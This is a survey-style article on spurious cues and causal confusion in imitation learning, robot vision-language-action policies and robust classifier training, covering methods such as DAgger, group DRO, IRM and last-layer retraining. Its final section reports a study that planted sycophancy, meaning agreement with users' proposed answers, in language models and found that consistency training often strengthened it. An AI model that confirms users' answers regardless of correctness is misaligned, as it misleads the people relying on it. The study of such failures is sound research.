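Steps 3 to 5 need a reward but no expert. Another version replaces the reward with an expert's answers. The program runs a mixture of the policies to collect situations and picks those where the policies' actions differ most, and an expert says what to do in them. A graph scores well if its policy matches the expert's answers.

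Both versions require information beyond the demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues first tried to find the causes from the MountainCar demonstrations alone, by measuring how much information each input adds about the expert's action once the preceding state and action are known. The values were 0.013 and 0.019 bits for the two real causes and 0.027 bits for the spurious cue. With values this small, a standard causal discovery algorithm would classify none of the three as a cause. The preceding state and action fully determine the car's current state, so the current state adds no information even though the expert relies on it.

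When it used trial runs, the method found the correct inputs in MountainCar and Hopper, and after tens of episodes it performed nearly as well as clones trained without the cue. GAIL, an older method that compares the learner's own runs with the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes to reach that level on Hopper. Asking the expert questions closed only part of the gap on these two tasks and did not help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy plays.

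For the Atari games, the researchers also had to turn pixels into a short list of inputs. They trained a separate network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, aiming for a "disentangled" description, in which each number describes one aspect of the scene, such as the position of the ball. Thirty numbers allow about a billion graphs, but with trial runs the clones still matched digit-free clones using compressed images in Pong and UpNDown. The method's choice of inputs in Pong was also sensible. When the researchers scrambled the numbers it had rejected and turned the result back into a picture, the digit changed but the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

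If each input number mixes several aspects of the scene, removing any of the numbers removes more than the cue. De Haan and colleagues tested this by rotating MountainCar's three inputs so that each new input blended the old ones. With the rotated inputs, the reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 trial episodes, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert questions.

The method did badly when other researchers tried it on harder tasks. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) used six simulated robots whose inputs gave joint positions but not speeds. The method could not run on two of them because they had too many inputs. On the other four it scored lower than ordinary cloning from two successive observations, for example 145 against 293 on Hopper. Wen and colleagues attribute the low scores to a failure to disentangle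 the inputs.

In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues object that the method's complexity grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The number of graphs does grow that fast, but step 4 fits only one weight per input because it assumes that each input adds to the reward separately. This assumption could mislead the search when two inputs are useful only together.

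### DAgger

A more direct way to use a live expert is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It repeats a simple loop, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes:

1. Train a clone on the expert's demonstrations.
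2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the clone, and go back to step 2.

The expert can also share control while the program collects data. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the acting policy in round t as β_t π* + (1 − β_t) π̂_t, where π* is the expert, π̂_t is the current clone and β_t is the expert's share.

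DAgger suits the dashboard problem because the clone's own mistakes produce the missing examples. A clone that relies on the light doesn't brake for a pedestrian when the light is off. The expert labels that image "brake", and the pair is added to the training data. The expert's own driving never produced an example in which the light was off and the right action was to brake.

DAgger's drawback is the number of questions the expert must answer. De Haan and colleagues found that it needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match their own method. In Wen and colleagues' tests, a simulated two-legged walker earned a reward of 701 after 100 questions and 2,170 after 1,000, close to the expert's 2,428. On a simulated humanoid, though, 500,000 questions yielded only 812 against the expert's 4,963, so something besides a spurious cue was probably holding the clones back.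 De Haan and colleagues also raise a safety concern about using human experts, since it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained clone gets into.

### Copycats and cars that stay stopped

An imitator can often infer the previous action even when no digit or dashboard light displays it, because two successive camera frames show how the car has just moved. Wen and colleagues give the example of a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. If the recording has 1,000 frames, a policy that always repeats the last action makes only one error, when the driver switches from brake to throttle, but when it controls the car, it never sets off. They call this the copycat problem and expect it wherever the expert's actions change slowly and recent observations reveal the previous action.

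One test for copying used a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six robot tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with an error about 8 times smaller on Hopper and 38 times smaller on the humanoid. Clones that repeated themselves more also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. One clone of the two-legged walker fell over because it kept its right knee extended when the knee should have bent, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

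Wen and colleagues' remedy trains two networks against each other. The first condenses the recent observations into a summary that the policy uses to choose its next action. The second tries to recover the previous action from that summary, and the first is trained to prevent this. Erasing everything about the previous action would hurt the policy, because the right next action is usually similar. The second network therefore also receives the expert's next action, so the first isn't rewarded for erasing what the two actions have in common. Combined with a limit on how much information the summary can hold, this method raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 on the walker, without any trial runs or questions to the expert. It requires knowing in advance that the previous action is the spurious cue, and it brought no significant improvement when the inputs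 were images.

Self-driving researchers had already run into a similar failure. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, usually on 10 hours of demonstrations by a program with access to information that the networks lacked. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction. In the demonstrations, a stationary car almost always stays still a moment later, so low speed predicts no acceleration. The networks learned this correlation, so they stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. More data didn't reliably help, because most driving is routine and informative moments are rare. In some tests, performance fell as the dataset grew.

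One fix was to train the part of the network that processes images to predict the car's speed as well. That part then has to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road or the state of a traffic light, so the policy depends less on the speed reading.

Samsami and colleagues measured inertia as the share of trips that failed because the car had hardly moved for at least 15 seconds before time ran out. They compressed an overhead view into 128 numbers and kept only the two whose past values helped to predict the car's speed. Compared with earlier methods, this reduced inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. Both figures matter because a car can avoid getting stuck by accelerating more, but it will then hit other cars more often. The selection rule, known as Granger causality, tests for prediction, so it identifies causes only if the data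 include every variable that matters.

### Checking an imitator for causal confusion

These experiments suggest two checks that don't require looking inside the network. One is to remove a suspect input, retrain, and see whether the imitator performs better in use, as it did in Wang and colleagues' driving test. An improvement is good evidence that the imitator had misused the input, but a lack of improvement proves little, because the same input can contain both a misleading cue and useful information. Wen and colleagues' clones did better with two observations than with one in five of six tasks, and on the running robot the reward rose from −38 to 820. The second observation let the clone calculate speeds, which it needed, but also revealed the previous action, which it copied. With the anti-copying method, the same two observations gave a reward of 1,250. Covering a real dashboard could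 also have a mixed effect, because it would hide the speedometer too.

The other check compares prediction error with performance in use. If a change to the model makes its predictions of the expert worse but its behaviour better, the original was probably relying on a correlation that held only in the demonstrations. On Hopper, the ordinary clone had an average squared error of 0.00089 on test demonstrations and scored 293. A version trained against copying had an error of 0.00948 but scored 683, so a developer choosing by prediction error would have kept the worse agent. Prediction error and performance can also diverge for other reasons, as they did on the physical robots of Allshire and colleagues, so a mismatch does not identify which input is responsible.

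Both checks require letting the imitator act, at least in a simulator. Wen and colleagues' measure of predictability then takes little extra work, because it uses only the logs of what the expert and the imitator did.

### Remedies that need neither a live expert nor a reward

Several later methods collect extra information during the demonstrations, so that nobody has to answer questions or score trial runs afterwards. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state of each demonstration. Banayeeanzade and colleagues record where people look, and Dai and colleagues have teachers mark the objects that matter.

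| Method | Extra information | Who demonstrates | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfrommer and colleagues | Randomly set starting states, with readings of the true state | A control program | Two simulated tasks |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Eye tracking | People | 15 Atari games, simulated driving |
| Dai and colleagues | Physical markers and spoken descriptions | People, in the tests on a real arm | Simulated and real robot arms |

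Pfrommer and colleagues use the fact that no action precedes the first moment of a demonstration. In one task, the agent must balance a pole on a cart, and a square in the corner of the image turns greener or redder depending on the last action. If the experimenter sets the cart and pole at random, the square's first colour is unrelated to either. The method keeps an input only if some part of the true state is statistically related both to the input's first value and to the expert's actions over the next few steps. The square fails this test, so the method masks it.

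Pfrommer and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and with unlimited data, the method will not mask an input the expert uses. On the pole task, the clone performed about as well as one for which the researchers had painted over the square by hand. On a simulated two-joint arm, it did somewhat worse than the hand-masked clone, probably because the compressed image mixed the cue with other features. The method therefore shares this weakness with de Haan and colleagues' method, although, unlike theirs, it needs no trial runs.

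Eye tracking avoids the need for a disentangled description. Banayeeanzade and colleagues turn the recorded gaze into a map of the image that is bright where the player looked during the current frame and shortly before and after it. During training, a penalty pushes the network's activity towards the bright regions. The trained network needs no eye tracker. Since players have no reason to look at the digit in the corner, the penalty discourages the network from using it.

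Gaze training raised scores by an average of 27.1% over ordinary cloning with the digit on the screen, and by 13.0% without it. The paper's headline figure of 179% compares the method's gain with the gains of other methods. But in 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained clone still scored lower with the digit than an ordinary clone did without it. In simulated driving, the improvement was 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that they did not design the method for the copycat problem. A network can learn from a driver's gaze that the car ahead matters, but not that it should ignore its own car's recent motion.

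Dai and colleagues ask the teacher more directly for the reasons. In the coffee example, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the cup and the coffee machine and says things like "pick up the cup" while guiding the arm. The markers' positions are tracked throughout the demonstration, and an image model finds the objects the teacher mentions. The robot first learns from images in which everything else is hidden, and part of its internal description is trained to match the marker positions. A second network then learns to produce the same description from the full images, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech when it works alone. In the coffee task, users took less than 15 seconds to attach the markers. The robots succeeded more often than those trained with other methods, particularly in new situations, and they also did better when every method got the same teaching time. The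 method assumes that teachers can say what guides them, but a person who relies on a subtle visual sign may not be able to.

### Large robot policies that ignore the instruction

The newest experiments concern vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that these models often rely on simple cues, even though developers build them on models trained on vast numbers of images and texts. The researchers told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes, to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

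Xing and colleagues trace this to how researchers assemble such collections. Laboratories contribute separate datasets, each with its own room, cameras and short list of tasks. Across the 27 datasets they examined, images within each dataset were far less varied than those in ordinary image collections, and the datasets hardly overlapped. The room's appearance can therefore indicate which tasks are likely.

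They quantify the link with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when task and viewpoint are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, it equals

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropy, in bits, of the tasks and of the viewpoints within each dataset. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the value falls to 1/3. But this decline partly reflects the normalisation. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset an episode came from, and so still rules out half the tasks. Only overlap between the datasets changes that.

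An experiment on a real robot arm supports the case for overlap. Xing and colleagues took π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, and trained it further on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. When they paired the instruction for one task with the other task's viewpoint, the robot succeeded 20% of the time and scored 0.6 on a scale of how strongly it followed the viewpoint. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75% and lowered the viewpoint score to 0. The original two tasks still appeared from only one viewpoint each, so the robot had learned from the third object that the camera position doesn't determine the task. Adding artificially generated images from the missing viewpoints helped less, with 55% success and a score of 0.15.

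More variety can also make things worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave every task its own viewpoint. The success rate of MiniVLA, a smaller model, dropped to zero on new combinations of task and viewpoint.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of crossed test to compare models trained on the same data. Each model learned two simulated tasks with very different camera angles. The researchers then tested it on both familiar and crossed pairings of instruction and angle, and counted how often it attempted the task it had learned with that angle.

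| Model | Success, familiar pairings | Success, crossed pairings | Attempts at the wrong task, crossed pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

A developer who tested only familiar pairings would have picked π0. SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task, but it rarely completed the right one, so avoiding the cue is not enough for success. SmolVLA-V1 differs from SmolVLA only in being built on an older vision-language model, so the training data alone do not determine how much a robot relies on a cue.

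The same difference appeared on a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, purple cups went left and green cups went right, and a blue towel lay in the background of the purple demonstrations. When these cues conflicted with the instructions, SmolVLA-V1 attempted the wrong side every time and SmolVLA did so in 27.5% of trials. Without the towel, SmolVLA-V1 attempted the wrong side in 17.5% of trials and SmolVLA in none.

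Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, adds a classifier that tries to predict the robot's task from the image features alone, while the part of the model that produces those features learns to make the classifier fail. Because this keeps changing the features, the written instruction becomes the more stable signal. On the crossed camera angles, π0 went from 0% to 48% success and stopped attempting the wrong task. With the cup and the towel, both SmolVLA models succeeded in more than 90% of crossed trials. The results for π0.5 were less reliable. After one of its three training runs, the model still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time, and average success on familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%. The researchers also used crossed trials to set the method's strength, which a developer who does not know the cue cannot do. Each experiment involved only two tasks.

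They also found a way to estimate the problem without running the robot. They fed the model the opening image of a recorded demonstration together with the instruction for the other task. They then compared h, the model's internal representation of the coming action, with its usual values for the instructed task (c_task) and for the task that normally goes with the image (c_cue):

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

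A positive m means the representation is closer to the task suggested by the image. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, m had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot attempted the wrong task. The check uses existing recordings, but the scene has to allow both tasks. If a picture shows only a cup, a model told to pick up a spoon has no correct action to choose.

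## Experiments with training methods meant to resist spurious cues

Researchers usually test general remedies for spurious cues on classifiers, because they can control exactly how often a cue appears with each label without running a robot. Waterbirds and Colored MNIST are two such tests common in the literature.

### Waterbirds and Colored MNIST

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds in front of a forest.

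| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that used only the background would score 95% on images like these, so researchers judge models by worst-group accuracy. The test set shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water, so even the groups that are rare in training have enough images to measure accuracy.

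The validation set, the held-out images used to choose training settings, is balanced in the same way. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a developer's own validation set would normally be as skewed as the training data, making good settings harder to choose.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Colored MNIST, in which the digits are tinted and a quarter of the labels are wrong. The training data come in two environments, or separate datasets for the same task. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. A model that used only colour would average 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test, while one that used only shape would score 75% in both.

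In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, and the exceptions in the training set show that the background is unreliable. In Colored MNIST, a model has to give up training accuracy to ignore colour, and the only evidence that colour is unreliable is that it predicts the label better in one training environment than in the other.

### Giving the rare groups more weight

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so misclassifying all of them adds little to the average training loss. The simplest remedy is group reweighting, which samples the four groups equally often. Those 56 images then make up a quarter of the examples sampled during training.

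Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights as training proceeds. It minimises the average error of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where n_g is the number of examples in group g. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each group a weight q_g, with all the weights adding up to 1.
2. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it, and compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
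3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
4. Update the model on the example, with a step proportional to q_g. Return to step 2.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) gives more weight to groups with high losses until the model improves on them. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with reweighting and 91.4% with group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 93.5% with group DRO. The adaptive weights mattered more on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another and words like "never" are the spurious cue. Worst-group accuracy there was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with reweighting and 77.7% with group DRO.

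Group DRO did not work with the usual training settings. A large network can fit every training image, including the rare ones, which leaves the worst-group objective with no training errors to reduce. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are rare, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights so that the networks could no longer fit every training image. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO but fell to 37.8% with ordinary training, which kept average error low at the expense of the rare group.

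Reweighting and group DRO require someone to know the cue and label every training example for it, but the labels can be imprecise. When Sagawa and colleagues grouped CelebA images by whether the person wore lipstick instead of by gender, and added four irrelevant attributes to the grouping, group DRO still reached 78.9%.

### Looking for relationships that hold in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant for developers who have data from several environments but no labels for the cue. Arjovsky and colleagues explain it with a cause X₁, an outcome Y and an effect X₂:

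Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise.

X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which differs between environments, and the noise in X₂ has variance 1. A regression that predicts Y from both variables gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 where σ² = 10 and 0.95 where σ² = 20. A regression on X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both environments. The change in the weight on X₂ shows that X₂ is an unreliable basis for prediction.

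IRM therefore looks for a representation of the input, Φ, for which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. The practical version minimises

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

R_e is the average error in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the model's output. If scaling the outputs slightly up or down would reduce the error in any environment, the gradient is not zero and the model receives a penalty whose size depends on λ. In Colored MNIST, a model that relies on shape should be 75% confident in both training environments, but a model that relies on colour should be 80% confident in one and 90% confident in the other, so it cannot avoid the penalty.

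With ordinary training, a network scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. With IRM, it scored 70.8% and 66.9%. The second figure is not far below the 73.0% that a network trained on grey digits scored in the test environment.

Later work found that this success depends on the training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, for linear models, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than dimensions in the features that change between them. Otherwise, some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the ideal one. For example, if the backgrounds of photographs varied in ten independent ways, the guarantee would require eleven environments. For nonlinear models, IRM fails unless the training environments roughly cover all the possible ones.

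Arjovsky and colleagues had derived a similar requirement for linear models but considered it pessimistic, because two environments were enough for Colored MNIST. IRM did less well on other versions of the test. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two colours, split 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training, although a network that saw only grey digits worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of IRM failed most clearly when colour was the stable feature and the digit was not.

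### Training again on the first model's mistakes

A model's own errors can reveal which examples contradict the cue. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this idea into a method known as JTT:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Build a new training set in which each listed example appears many times and every other example appears once.
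4. Train a new model on this set.

"Just Train Twice" (Liu et al., 2021) trains a model briefly, lists the training examples it misclassifies, and then trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. The list is useful because a briefly trained model has often learned the cue but not yet memorised the exceptions. In the Waterbirds dataset, where the background usually matches the type of bird, the list included 87.5% of the waterbirds pictured on land. These images made up 19.1% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% with standard training to 86.7%.

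The mix of groups on the list mattered more than the particular images. When Liu and colleagues replaced each listed image with a random one from the same group, accuracy barely changed (86.0%). But when they removed the waterbirds on water, accuracy fell to 80.7%. Those images fit the cue, but waterbirds of any kind are a minority in the training set, and the new model benefited from training on more of them.

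### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested whether networks that rely on a spurious cue have also learned the real features. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, a network scored 73.8% on the worst group. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 93.7%. The score of another network, which had never seen a bird on the wrong background, rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but their last layer gave the background too much weight.

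Kirichenko and colleagues' results qualify Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore complex features when a simple one is available. Kirichenko's team repeated the experiment with images that paired a handwritten digit with a harder picture. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, the team could recover the harder feature from the network's internal representation almost as accurately as a network trained on that feature alone. This worked much less well when the digit always matched and the harder pictures were photographs of cars and trucks.

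Their method, deep feature reweighting, replaces only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network with a logistic regression fitted to a small dataset in which all the groups are equally common. The balanced data determine how much weight each feature should get, as the single case with s = −x did in the linear example. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the method with earlier ones on Waterbirds.

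| Method | Examples that need cue labels | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% |
| JTT | Validation set, to choose settings | 86.7% |
| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | Training and validation sets | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, to choose settings and retrain | 92.9% |

Retraining the last layer on the balanced subset did better than JTT, even though the subset can contain at most 224 images because the smallest of the four groups has 56. On MultiNLI, last-layer retraining reached 74.7%, below group DRO's 77.7%.

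Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that using features from all layers significantly raised worst-group accuracy on several standard tests. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same limit when they tried to make a network classify objects by shape instead of texture. On images where the two conflicted, the network initially classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%.

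### The labels needed to choose settings

JTT trains without cue labels but needs them to choose settings, such as when to stop training the first model. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The CelebA result was lower than that of ordinary training with settings chosen using cue labels. With only 119 labelled validation images, though, JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, and with half as many it reached 76.0%. The greater difficulty is that somebody has to know what the cue is before they can label it.

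IRM also depends on its settings. According to *Fishr* (2021), the settings for the original Colored MNIST experiment came from a random search over 50 trials and included a penalty weight λ of about 91,257. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method for coping with new environments is incomplete without a rule for choosing such settings. They compared carefully tuned ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including IRM and group DRO, on seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks and gave each method the same number of attempts to find good settings.

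The Colored MNIST scores are averages over runs that each held out a different environment for testing, so they are not directly comparable to the 66.9% reported earlier.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

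IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers chose its settings with data from the test environment, which a developer preparing for an unknown shift does not have. Averaged across all seven datasets, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point, however the researchers chose the settings. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training further and outperformed the newer specialised methods on the same collection of datasets.

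This is strong evidence against methods meant to improve robustness in general, but it is less relevant to known spurious cues. In most of the seven datasets, a new environment changes how the images look, for example from photographs to cartoons. Colored MNIST is the only one in which it changes how a feature relates to the label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used whole environments as the groups for group DRO, so the method had no labels that separated the cue from the answer. On Waterbirds, where group DRO had such labels, it beat ordinary training by more than 15 points. The cue labels probably account for much of that gain, since even ordinary training did well on a small balanced subset.

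### Finding the affected examples by blurring them

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a way to find the exceptions without cue labels or the need to stop training at the right moment. After ordinary training, the network classifies nearly every training image correctly, so its errors no longer reveal the exceptions. Kumar suggests that the network still applies one general rule to the majority but memorises the exceptions one by one. If so, its answers on the exceptions should be easier to change.

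The test blurs each training image and checks whether the predicted label changes. Kumar tried it on Waterbirds.

| Group | Images | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test flagged 462 images, of which 169 were real exceptions. It found about 70% of the exceptions, but nearly two thirds of the flagged images were false alarms.

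To correct the model, Kumar divides each type of bird into flagged and unflagged images and retrains the network, sampling the four sets equally often. About 39 of the flagged waterbirds are on land and 37 are on water, so roughly half of them are exceptions. Sampling them as often as the unflagged waterbirds raises the share of waterbirds shown on land from 5% to about 26%. For landbirds, the share shown on water rises from 5% to about 18%. Even imperfect detection can therefore make the training data much more balanced, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the mix of groups matters more than the exact images.

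The method raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% without any cue labels. Kumar raised it to 85.8% by balancing the groups with their true labels, so the method achieved about four fifths of that gain.

Blurring may work because it makes the network rely on the background, rather than because of memorisation. It removes the fine details of a bird but leaves the broad shapes and colours of a lake or forest. A network that can no longer make out the bird may use the background instead, and its answer will then change whenever the background suggests the wrong bird. If so, the method depended on the cue being large and coarse. Blurring might erase a small cue, such as the metal marker on an X-ray, and flag the wrong images. Kumar tested one dataset with one training run and one strength of blur, so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

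### Newer comparisons

Other methods that use no cue labels have also come close to those that do. *SAGE* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds for one of them, DISC. On MetaShift, another image test, DISC scored 73.5%, slightly above the 72.8% for last-layer retraining with labels.

Good scores on the standard tests may overstate how well these methods work. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that group DRO protects against changes in how common each group is, but not against changes within a group. A model trained on 56 waterbirds on land might do badly on waterbirds that look different from those 56. On tests with such changes in the rare groups, existing robust methods consistently failed, while a version of group DRO designed to handle these changes did well.

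*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) criticises the usual tests for making it artificially easy to choose settings. It evaluates group DRO, last-layer retraining and other methods with very little training and validation data and an extremely strong spurious correlation. It tests each method that needs group labels with the true labels and again with automatically inferred ones, since developers rarely have the true labels.

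### Whether broad pretraining removes the problem

Developers now usually build an image classifier by taking a network pretrained on a large and varied collection of images and training it further on their own task. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gives this as one of the main reasons to think that a modern network would be unlikely to learn to detect the weather instead of tanks.

The argument for pretraining is that a crude cue rarely works across a large collection of images. ImageNet, the usual choice, has over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, taken by many people with many cameras. Brightness might separate two of those categories but would fail on most of the others, so training favours features that work more widely. This effect grows stronger as a network trains on more data and more tasks. A pretrained network already has good features for edges and shapes when it is trained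 on a small, biased dataset, so it should be less likely to rely on brightness. Developers also crop, recolour and brighten the training images at random, which makes many simple cues useless.

The essay supports this with results from classifiers tested on datasets they weren't trained on. The accuracy of a classifier trained to recognise cars in ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% when it was tested on another collection. Dataset bias therefore reduced its accuracy substantially, but the classifier had still learned something about cars.

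However, a varied collection can contain cues of its own. Kirichenko and colleagues note that most ImageNet pictures labelled "butterfly" show flowers, and most pictures of tench, a fish, show the person who caught it. They tested an ImageNet-trained network on nine broad categories. It was right 92% of the time when objects appeared on a black background, but only 86% on the background of another picture. Adding more images of the same kind would not remove a correlation that holds throughout the collection.

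The smaller dataset for the final task can also introduce a cue. The Waterbirds networks in these comparisons all started from pretrained weights, yet their worst-group accuracies after ordinary training were only between 57% and 75%. The tank essay describes a similar case from a competition to classify photographs of fish. Pretrained networks did well at first but failed on the organisers' validation photographs because they had learned which boat went with which fish. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that random changes to the images help only if they happen to disrupt the cue. Cropping or brightening a picture does not replace a water background with a land one.

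The earlier robot experiments give mixed evidence on whether pretraining helps. Xing and colleagues' policies followed the camera's viewpoint despite large-scale pretraining, but in Gerigk and colleagues' tests, a newer pretrained model made SmolVLA much less likely to attempt the wrong task.

Better pretraining can therefore reduce a model's reliance on a spurious cue and makes that reliance quicker to correct. Kirichenko and colleagues could retrain the last layer of an ImageNet network in minutes on a single graphics processor because the network had already learned the useful features. But pretraining alone does not ensure that the final stage of training gives those features enough weight.

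### Consistency training on models with a planted shortcut

Large language models can learn planted cues too. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" appeared with sentiment scores of 3 or 4. They reversed this link in the test reviews, then tested whether consistency training would weaken or entrench the shortcut.

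Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts or to repeats of the same prompt. It is popular because it needs few human labels. In five of the seven methods in the study, the model writes its own training answers, for example by producing several and keeping the one it is most confident in. The other two methods compare a plain prompt with a version that contains a misleading cue. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to give the same answer to both, while activation consistency training (ACT) trains its internal activations to match.

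The five methods that generate answers had no systematic effect on the "ambiance" shortcut. The shortcut became weaker in half of 173 runs, and none of the five changed the error rate by as much as four percentage points on average. BCT reduced the error rate by an average of 13.2 points and ACT raised it by 9.5, but these averages come from only 20 runs each. BCT helped in 14 of its runs and ACT in 6, which could easily happen by chance.

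The study also planted sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. To create it, Africa and Mani trained models to confirm users' proposed answers to arithmetic problems, and those answers were always correct. The user's proposal was therefore also a spurious cue, since it perfectly predicted the correct answer during training. Consistency training usually made the sycophancy worse. The five methods that generate answers reduced it in only 25% of 174 runs, and ACT increased it by an average of 18.8 points.

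Africa and Mani think the difference depends on how stable a behaviour is. Their sycophantic models praised and confirmed the user's answer in much the same way every time, so training them to agree with themselves reinforced that behaviour. Choosing or refining answers also seems to matter. When they trained models on the models' own first answers, without any selection, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points, but when the models revised their answers first, it rose by 7.8 points.

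Consistency training increased sycophancy most in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. It raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points across the base versions of Llama 3.1, a family of openly available models, but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani advise correcting stable failures like sycophancy before applying consistency training, and testing the model again afterwards.

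## Audits of human-labelled text and medical images

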